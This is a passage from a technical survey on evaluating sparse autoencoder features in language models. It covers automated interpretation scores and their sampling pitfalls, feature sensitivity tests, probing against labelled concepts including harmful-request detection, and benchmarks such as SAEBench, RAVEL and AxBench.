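None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues tested in this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The procedure classified with high confidence 236 of them as something other than reasoning features.

This is strong evidence against naming any of these features "reasoning", but many useful features would fail the same test. The "starts with S" feature from the section on absorption would fail on "short", and a feature for one kind of reasoning could stop activating if the paraphrase switched to another kind. It would help to know how many uncontroversial features pass. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning might be spread over many features or mixed with verbal cues in a single feature, and their results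 do not rule out either possibility.

Steering results do not settle the dispute. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with three of their candidates, at the same relative strength as Galichin and colleagues. Two of the features reduced accuracy on AIME from 26.7% to 20% and 10%, and the third left it unchanged. All three reduced accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. These results do not contradict the earlier gains, because the features and the model were different. Ma and colleagues note that prompting a model with suitable words can improve its scores on such tests. A feature for "wait" could also improve scores by making the model write the word more often and think for longer. This explanation does not fit the best AIME result well, since the answers became slightly shorter in that case.

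#### Why a sparse code might prefer the words

Ma and colleagues offer a simple model of why an SAE would pick up the words and lose the reasoning. Each activation vector during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of typical length 1, spread evenly over many other perpendicular directions. It stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, so it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly without a sparsity penalty. With an L1 penalty, the best code reduces the size of each activation by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

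With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue's activation drops from 1 to 0.8. The other directions each have a typical strength of 0.1, half the cut-off of 0.2, so about 95% of them become zero. The code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the rest, although the two parts started out the same size.

The argument depends on reasoning having no direction of its own that recurs across texts. If it had one, the SAE would keep it for the same reason it keeps the cue. The model therefore explains why an SAE would learn features for words rather than for reasoning if reasoning is spread out, but it is not evidence that reasoning is spread out. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof about trained SAEs.

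### Taking a feature to new data

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether features chosen on one dataset work on others. They studied answerability, or whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, they searched Gemma Scope SAEs with about 131,000 features for the single features that best detected answerability. On further SQuAD examples, the best features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%.

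The features and the probe both performed unevenly on other datasets. In the later of the two layers studied, several features and the probe did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if it uses an undefined variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of questions about passages. The features did badly on yes-or-no questions. Some features did better than the probe on questions about the age of a famous or unknown person, where the probe did badly. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

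In the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the famous people, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. So at least part of the problem was the data used to choose features. The results also raise the question of whether answerability is one concept. Noticing an undefined variable and knowing an actor's age may have little in common inside a model, in which case we shouldn't expect a single feature to cover both.

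Spurious correlations probably don't fully explain why features fail to transfer. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined probes built on SAE features for three tasks on which they generalised poorly. Removing features whose automatically written descriptions looked irrelevant to the task recovered only a modest part of the lost performance, so the paper concludes that spurious correlations are not the main cause. However, this method misses spurious features whose descriptions look relevant. For example, a feature that responds to brackets but is labelled "medicine" would stay in a probe for medical text.

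Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary provide a way to check an SAE against new data without labels. On foreign-language text and code, the GPT-2 SAE had more violations as the data became less similar to its training text, while on English Wikipedia it had none between pairs of features. A rise in violations is therefore a warning that the SAE no longer fits the data, but it does not identify which features now have misleading names.

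These violations are compatible with the 26% to 59% of shared features that Peng and colleagues found. Dorrell applied one fixed dictionary to new text, while Peng and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each corpus. Two dictionaries can share half their features and still each describe the other's training text badly.

### Checks before accepting a name

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The second corpus should break the association that the first might have created. A history journal with numbered references would be ideal for testing the bracket feature, while more medical papers would be useless. If the feature fires in the history journal, "medicine" is the wrong interpretation. If it doesn't fire in a corpus without brackets, that is weak evidence for either interpretation, because both could be consistent with it.

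Minimal pairs, two texts that differ in only one respect, need no second corpus. Four short texts are enough to separate the two names:

| Text | If the feature detects brackets | If it detects medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical sentence with a bracket | fires | fires |
| Same medical sentence without it | silent | fires |
| History sentence with a bracket | fires | silent |
| Same history sentence without it | silent | silent |

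Only the two middle rows distinguish the names, and in a mostly medical corpus nearly all the strongest passages would be of the first kind. The pair must also isolate the intended concept. In the test with famous people, the two versions of a question differ only in the person named, such as Gerard Butler or Tania Scott. A feature that separates them may detect whether the question can be answered, but it may equally detect whether the name is famous.

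Token insertion extends this check to cases where nobody has guessed the confusing cue, because it takes the cue from the tokens that activate the feature most strongly. Researchers should also insert the same number of unrelated tokens, because any out-of-place word can disturb the activations. If the feature responds to its own tokens but not to the unrelated ones, those tokens are enough to activate it, and naming it after a broader concept requires other evidence.

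Paraphrasing a text tests for the opposite error, in which a feature misses the concept when the usual words are absent. Someone first has to confirm that the paraphrase still contains the concept, which is easy for "mentions a bridge" and hard for "reconsiders an earlier step". If the feature does not fire on the paraphrase, its name is too broad, but another feature may fire for the concept instead, as happened with "short". Checking which features fire on the paraphrase but not on the original can show whether the SAE has split the concept or missed it altogether.

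## Testing a description against the feature's activations

A million feature descriptions are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have language models write the descriptions and test them. Each test produces an automated interpretation score, which researchers also average over many features to compare whole SAEs. The meaning of a score such as 0.9 depends heavily on which texts were used in the test.

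### From activating texts to a score

Bills and colleagues (2023) introduced the method for neurons in GPT-2, using GPT-4 to write and test the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version for SAE features, which works as follows:

1. Run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE, and record where each feature fires.
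2. Show a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description.
3. Give this description to a second model, the judge, along with other passages, and ask it to predict the feature's activity.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The passages in step 3 should be ones the description's writer has not seen. Otherwise, the description may fit them only because the writer saw them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a recent version of this pipeline's code had also given 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature to the model that wrote the description.

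The main variants differ in what the judge predicts. In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In detection, the judge predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a whole passage. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether the marks fit the description. If the description is about the "tight end" position in American football, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on football coaches are not.

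SAEBench, the benchmark suite by Karvonen and colleagues, uses a form of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the judge predicts which held-out passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Chen reports that the passages are unmarked and 21 tokens long, usually with the strongest activation in the middle.

Cost is one reason for the newer variants. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $590 with detection and $680 with fuzzing, but $18,700 with token-by-token simulation. Fuzzing scores also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings of 81 descriptions, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

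The variants can give the same description very different scores. On 800 descriptions, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but the correlation between simulation and detection was only 0.44. One feature, described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. It typically activates on the word "is". The judge could easily match a marked "is" to the description, but nearly every English passage contains some verb that fits, so the description did not help it pick out the passages that activate the feature. Another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could not predict which parts of an address would activate the feature.

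### Strong activations or all of them

Both the writer and the judge can work from only the strongest activations or from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written in these two ways, testing each on 100 passages where the feature was inactive and 100 where it was active, ten from each tenth of the activation range. Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the active ones, especially the weak ones, and scored lower on average on both fuzzing and detection. A test that used only the strongest activations would not have revealed this weakness.

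One feature fires on "buffer" and similar words. The model described it as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things when given only the feature's strongest activations. When given examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote a longer description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broad one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

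Sampling the whole range of activations can also produce a worse description. For a feature that fires on food, particularly leftovers, the description based on the strongest examples scored 0.89 on both tests. When the examples came from the whole range, the description was a vague one about prepositions, articles and possession, and it scored little better than chance. The weak activations may have been noise, or they may have followed a pattern the model did not detect.

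Image SAEs show a similar difference between strong and weak activations when features are compared with image classes instead of descriptions. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) measured how often the images that activate a feature belong to its most common class. For a TopK SAE with 32 active features on one vision model, the share was 24% when every activation counted equally and 42% when strong activations counted more. With 128 active features, the shares fell to 7% and 22%. A low share does not prove that a feature mixes concepts, because the feature may represent something broader than one image class. But the images that activate a feature most strongly make it look more consistent than it is across all its activations.

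### Random texts or near misses

The choice of silent passages matters just as much. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only when the word means a financial institution, and the description is "the word bank". Few random passages contain the word, so the judge will correctly predict silence on nearly all of them. Only passages about river banks would show that the description is too broad.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that because most features fire on less than 0.1% of text, random passages where a feature does not fire cannot show whether it responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. They suggest taking near misses from passages that activate features with similar decoder directions. Earlier work they cite found that many descriptions do not distinguish between such features.

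*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines the same weakness in descriptions written by people. In what it calls the largest public collection of expert annotations, 82.1% of features had a description that also described other features. Testing one feature at a time cannot detect this, because each description can still pass its own test. The paper therefore proposes an additional score for how well a description distinguishes its feature from others.

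Two features can share a description that is true of both. If "starts with L" has split into an uppercase and a lowercase feature, the description "starts with L" fits the activations of each. But anyone who uses it to predict where the uppercase feature fires will wrongly expect it to fire on words that start with a lowercase "l" too.

### What 0.90 means for a rare feature

Fuzzing and detection usually use about equal numbers of activating and silent examples, although silent tokens are far more common in ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and a judge using its description correctly identifies 90% of the activating tokens (sensitivity) and 90% of the silent ones (specificity). The score on a balanced test is 0.90.

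In a million tokens of ordinary text, the feature activates on 1,000. The judge correctly predicts 900 of these activations but also predicts activations on 99,900 of the 999,000 tokens where the feature is inactive. Only 900 of its 100,800 predicted activations, or about 0.9%, are correct.

If we take the judge's answers as correct, the described concept has a precision of 90% and a recall below 1%, in the terms used for the apostrophe feature. But some of the false alarms may be the judge's mistakes rather than cases the feature missed, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

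A higher balanced score need not mean that more of the predicted activations are real:

| Activations recognised | Silent tokens rejected | Balanced score | Predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 90% | 0.95 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 99.91% | 0.95 | 50% |

The last two descriptions have the same score, but the second is about fifty times more reliable when it predicts an activation. A typical test could not measure that reliability. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on 100 random silent tokens, its false-alarm rate could be about 3%, and then only about 3% of the activations it predicts would be real.

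The effect is weaker for detection, where the judge predicts whole passages. If activations are spread evenly through the text, about 3% of 32-token passages contain at least one. With the same 90% rates, 23% of the passages the judge picks would activate the feature.

Testing on natural text removes the distortion but makes plain accuracy useless. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, a judge that always predicts that it is inactive will be right 99.9% of the time. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns against mean accuracy for this reason. A natural sample also has to be large, since finding 100 activations of such a feature takes about 100,000 tokens.

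In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 metrics penalise both descriptions that are too narrow and descriptions that are too broad. They imitated the first by randomly removing half of a concept's positive labels, and the second by adding extra positive labels. A reliable metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five metrics passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Checking only whether the concept is present on the strongest activations failed, because this cannot distinguish a description such as "pets" from the broader "animals".

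Correlation also failed when computed on the mix of top-activating and random texts that is standard for simulation. The choice of sample can matter a lot. In the example above, with predictions and activations treated as simply on or off, their correlation falls from 0.80 on the balanced test to 0.08 on natural text, and F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.02.

### A feature with two rare triggers

A mixed feature can pass such tests too. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) imagine a feature that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The feature has roughly a 73% chance of never firing in 100 random passages of 32 tokens. The description "Socrates" would then look perfect, as would any other description that led the judge to predict no activation in any of the passages.

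Adding activating passages does not fully solve the problem. Suppose Socrates accounts for 90% of the activations and all of the strongest ones, and the judge makes no mistakes in applying a description:

| Activating passages in a balanced test | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| strongest only | "Socrates" | 1.00 |
| whole range | "Socrates" | 0.95 |
| whole range | "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 1.00 |

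If the two triggers were equally common, the description "Socrates" would still score 0.75 on the whole range. That score would hardly stand out, because the median detection score for the features Paulo and colleagues tested was about 0.74.

The problem in the last row is more basic, because the feature responds to two unrelated concepts even though its description is completely accurate. A high score shows that someone can describe where the feature fires, not that the feature is monosemantic. The description that covered both buffers and Buffy scored well for a similar reason, although that feature may just represent words containing "buff". Checking the description for an "or" between unrelated things would catch some of these cases, at least when the writer has noticed both triggers.

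### Scores without reading the description

The way researchers build the test items can also reveal the right answers. Chen studied fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each passage was 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the activating ones had their strongest activation on the middle token. The rule "answer yes if the middle token is marked" scored 0.979 without using the description or the text. The language models that judged these runs scored 0.838.

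Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code, and their exact positions in the silent passages are uncertain. If those positions are chosen at random, the rule scores 0.880, which is not reliably better than the judges. But another rule, which uses only the number of marks, scores 0.969, because silent passages had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

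The judges do not seem to have relied on the middle position. They accepted most activating passages whose middle token was unmarked and rejected every silent passage whose middle token was marked. But each judge had only 16 such passages, and it is unclear whether the number of marks influenced the judges.

Simulation has a similar weakness because it pools the tokens of all passages into one correlation. A judge can score well by predicting which passages are active overall, without knowing which tokens matter. Chen splits the score into two parts:

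$$\text{score} = W\sqrt{(1-v)(1-u)} + B\sqrt{v\,u}$$

Here $W$ is the correlation within passages, $B$ is the correlation between passage averages, $v$ is the share of the activations' variance that lies between passages, and $u$ is the same share for the predictions. If the judge predicts each passage's true average for every token in that passage, then $u = 1$ and $B = 1$, so the first term disappears and the score is $\sqrt{v}$.

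On 400 neurons from the dataset of Bills and colleagues, $\sqrt{v}$ averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Knowing the true averages is an unrealistic advantage, but a method without it also beat GPT-4. The files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and predicting activity on those five scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see this order and could not have used it, so the result only shows how little is needed to reach a score of this size.

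Chen also tested descriptions on passages cut at random positions. For 49 SAE features, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, so the descriptions carry information. Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored passages, but the features ranked similarly on both sets of passages, with a correlation of 0.73. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the cues, because the sets also differed in passage length and in the share of silent passages. Chen found no clear evidence that the cues change how the features rank, and recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

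### Writing new texts to see whether the feature fires

The tests so far mostly start with a feature's activations and check whether a description fits them. They rarely include cases where the concept is present but the feature doesn't fire. Suppose a concept occurs on 0.2% of tokens and the feature fires on half of those. A random sample of 100 tokens where the feature doesn't fire would contain about 0.1 missed cases on average, so most tests would include none.

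The reverse test starts with texts that should activate the feature and measures how often they do. This share is the feature's sensitivity, which is essentially recall and differs from the judge's sensitivity above. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a language model to write texts that fit a description and others that narrowly miss it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting texts that activate the feature and the share of near misses that don't. A feature that activates on 90% of the fitting texts but stays inactive on only 20% of the near misses scores 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.55.

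If a text that fits the description fails to activate the feature, either the description is too broad or the feature misses some cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description. They give GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 short passages that activate a feature, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. Adding automatically written descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

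They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that fired on no more than a fifth. Most of the high-scoring features passed, but their interpretation scores would not have identified those that failed. Across all 2,061 features tested, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.24.

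Bad imitations among the new texts could also cause low sensitivity. To check this, people compared texts with a feature's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from those passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages, so poor imitation explains few of the failures.

This test can still make a feature look better than it is. The new texts mostly resemble those that activate the feature most strongly, so they may leave out less typical cases of the concept. They also tend to use the same typical words. A feature that detects only the word "wait" could have perfect sensitivity, because almost every imitation of its examples would contain "wait". Finding this error requires texts reworded to avoid "wait", as in the tests by Ma and colleagues.

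Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs tested at smaller dictionary sizes, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. We would expect both trends if absorption causes many of the missed cases, but Tian and colleagues did not test for the cause. They also excluded features that were too rare or that needed a longer context to fire. This removed 51% of features in the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% in the million-feature SAEs, so the true difference between the two widths could be larger or smaller.

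#### When more active features make each one less stable

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found nearly the opposite pattern. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, then checked whether features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. These are the averages for features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which they call rare:

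| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising $k$ made these features much less stable, while changing the width had little effect. Reconstruction improved as $k$ grew, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would have meant choosing the one with the least stable features.

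Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to how TopK selects features. At a large $k$, the scores near the cut-off are close together, so a small change in wording can push a feature out. In one case, a feature ranked 128th, the last place available, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. At the largest width and $k$, features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those furthest from it.

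This suggests a way to reconcile the two studies, though nobody has tested it. Tian and colleagues started mostly from a feature's strongest activations, which are usually far from any cut-off. Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the marginal ones that a larger $k$ adds. Allowing more features to fire could therefore make strong activations more reliable while adding many weak, unreliable ones.

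The studies also differ in other ways. Huang and colleagues averaged each text's activation vectors before applying the SAE, although they had trained it to reconstruct single tokens. Their "rare" features are common by SAE standards, and they left features below 0.5% out of these averages. A paraphrase may also remove the word or grammatical form that a feature correctly represents, in which case the feature should stop firing.

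They then added a training loss that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.93, and there was none on Gemma-2-9B.

### Weighting features by their share of the activation

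An SAE's overall interpretation score is normally a plain average over sampled features. Suppose a dictionary has 100 features. One accounts for 40% of all activation and scores 0.3, while the other 99 each score 0.9. The plain average is 0.89, but the average weighted by activation is 0.66. The weighted average better reflects how well the descriptions would serve someone reading the features active on a typical input.

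Zhang and Wang designed a test to make this difference visible, called Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME). A feature's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

If three features fire at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. DAME averages each feature's dominance over inputs, sorts the features into four equal groups from most to least dominant, and samples from each group. It uses dominance to choose which features to compare, but not to score them.

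For that score, the judge receives a description and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of the feature's activation range. It has to rank the texts by activation strength, and only a completely correct order counts, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Unlike on/off tests, this checks whether the description accounts for activation strength. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly has the judge sort documents into ranges of activation strength.

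On 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared correct descriptions with versions that swapped the causes of strong and medium activation. DAME scored the correct description higher every time, while on/off tests did so for at most 22 features. Each DAME question also includes a text with high activation, which avoids random samples in which a rare feature never fires. But an accurate description of two unrelated triggers could still get a perfect score, so DAME does not directly measure monosemanticity either.

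#### The most dominant features score lower

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 features. The most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The dominant features scored lower in about 65% of SAEs. The gap was clearest for BatchTopK and TopK SAEs, at 5.9 and 5.1 percentage points. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed small differences in the opposite direction, which were not statistically significant and may reflect their high L0.

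The 2.3-point gap is small, and a lower score does not prove that a feature mixes concepts. Dominant features probably include many of the dense ones that Sun and colleagues studied, such as features for position in the text, which are hard to describe from short examples. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire about equally often, so frequency alone does not explain it. They also found it in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they could check features against known concepts without a language model. In these SAEs, the activations of dominant features were less often confined to a single concept.

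Dominant features were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, a feature in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Such partners need not fire together. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fired 316 times, on "the", and another fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired on the same token only 7 times. But their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, and adding either to the model's activations made the same word, "aim", more likely. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Each feature could get an accurate description and a high score from its own activating texts, but a reader could not tell from the descriptions that the two features have nearly the same effect.

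Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but dominance measures only a feature's share of the SAE's activations. A feature with a small activation may affect later layers and the next word more than one with a large activation does.

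## Testing a feature against labelled concepts and by intervention

An automated interpretation score tests a description that a language model wrote from examples of the feature firing. Researchers can also start from a concept they already have labels for and test whether one feature or a few classify it as well as a linear probe does. They can also change the feature's activation and observe the model's output. A feature can do well on one of these last two tests and badly on the other, because labels test what makes it fire and interventions test how it affects the output.

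### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the largest comparison with labels. The tasks include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they passed Gemma-2-9B's activation vector at the last token through a Gemma Scope SAE. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression probe on them.

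Five baseline classifiers used the original activation vector: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Reporting the best test score from many SAEs would favour them by luck, so the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each task and measured its test score. They then repeated this without the SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they did not help when up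 to half of the training labels were wrong. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful features might overfit less.

SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single feature, automatically described as "mentions of living rooms", scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not fire on the French phrase, so it detects the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

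An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2% when the probes used only the last token. But the baselines still used only the last token. When they could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

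### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on one concept, whether a user is asking for something harmful. Their training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. A further test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and disguises.

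A linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B scored an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation prompts and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. No single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could fit even the training set. With around 20 features, SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Some of the information was already missing from the SAE's reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. On ordinary test prompts it scored only 0.0018 lower, so testing on those alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

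Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer the general explanation that SAE probes start at a disadvantage because a reconstruction contains less information than the original. But the total amount of information matters less than how much of it a linear classifier can use. ReLU features can recover concepts that a linear readout cannot, as in the earlier example with two concepts stored in one number, so an SAE could beat a linear probe in principle. The results suggest that this advantage rarely matters for the concepts tested so far.

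Smith and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the SAEs lack the relevant concepts or represent them badly. Another possibility they give is that "harmful intent", as the datasets define it, is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail. Sam Marks of Anthropic pressed this second point in the discussion of the results, arguing that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and provide little evidence about whether the SAE has found the right ones. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that either the SAE failed to find the right concepts or harmful intent is not one of the model's concepts.

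I think Marks is right that the probing results can't show whether features match the model's concepts. But they do show that a developer with labelled examples of harmful requests should use a linear probe, which takes less compute and is almost perfect in this case. Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team made research on SAEs a lower priority, though it did not consider them useless.

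### What SAEBench adds

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs with one another on eight measures. Besides reconstruction, automated interpretation, absorption and sparse probing, the suite includes four tests that edit features. One tries to remove knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other knowledge. Another, RAVEL, edits facts about an entity. The remaining two set features to zero and measure the effect on classifiers:

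- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier of professions that has also learned to rely on gender. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most relevant to one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this damages the classifier for that class but not the others.

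Setting features to zero is a stricter test than steering. If ten features share a concept, strengthening one may be enough to change the model's behaviour, but removing the concept requires setting all ten to zero.

The two ablation tests have proved unreliable. Chanin found that both scores fell over the course of SAE training when the tests removed 500 features. On synthetic data, SCR scores were higher for SAEs that matched the true directions less well when the test removed many features. Chanin advises against using either test. This weakens some evidence for particular designs, including OrtSAE's advantage at removing unwanted associations and the finding by Leask and colleagues that wider SAEs are worse at removing one class without damaging others.

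Chanin also ran the tests five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. From the variation, he calculated how far apart two scores must be before a single run of each can separate two SAEs:

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature probing, original datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| One-feature probing, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
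| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The second row uses the datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, which SAEBench added after its publication. Chanin found this version the most reliable of the tests he audited. But when he compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random starting points, he could confidently distinguish the designs on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. Supporting a claim that a small change to an SAE improves its concepts therefore requires several training runs.

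SAEBench ranks SAEs against each other, so a high rank does not mean an SAE is the best tool for the task. Karvonen and colleagues note that other methods beat SAEs on several of its tests.

### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. To move Paris to Japan while keeping its language French, the SAEBench version works like this:

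1. Run "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the model and record which SAE features are active on each.
2. Learn a mask, a list of which feature values to copy from Tokyo to Paris.
3. Decode the edited features and put the resulting vector back into the model in place of the one for Paris.
4. Check whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) and still says that people there speak French (the isolation score).

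The final score is the average of the two. If the SAE has only a composite feature for "France and the French language", no mask can change the country without also affecting the language, so the test can reveal features that combine attributes. But a mask may copy many features, so a high score shows only that some group of features separates country from language, not that each has its own feature.

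Averaging the cause and isolation scores also makes weak results look better than they are. An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Copying everything from Tokyo should give roughly the reverse scores. Both edits average about 0.5, so the 0.706 in Chanin's table is less than halfway from a trivial edit to a perfect one.

Chanin's repeated runs suggest that the cause and isolation scores trade off. Across seeds, the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019, but the average of the two scores had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so isolation must fall by nearly as much as cause rises. Some learned masks evidently make the model place Paris in Japan more often but also disturb more of the city's other attributes.

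### Steering and AxBench

A common way to steer a model with a feature is to compute

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, $m_i$ its usual or maximum activation, and $\alpha$ a strength that the researcher picks. If the feature represents cake, the model should bring cake into its answers.

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues (2025), compared this with other ways of controlling a model on 500 concepts. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single zero makes the score zero. For example, a fluent answer that keeps mentioning cake scores 0 if it ignores the question. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5.

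According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it on suitable responses both beat SAE steering. AxBench also tested concept detection, where four baselines did better than the SAE, including logistic regression and asking a language model. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy instruction, which makes the steering result less surprising.

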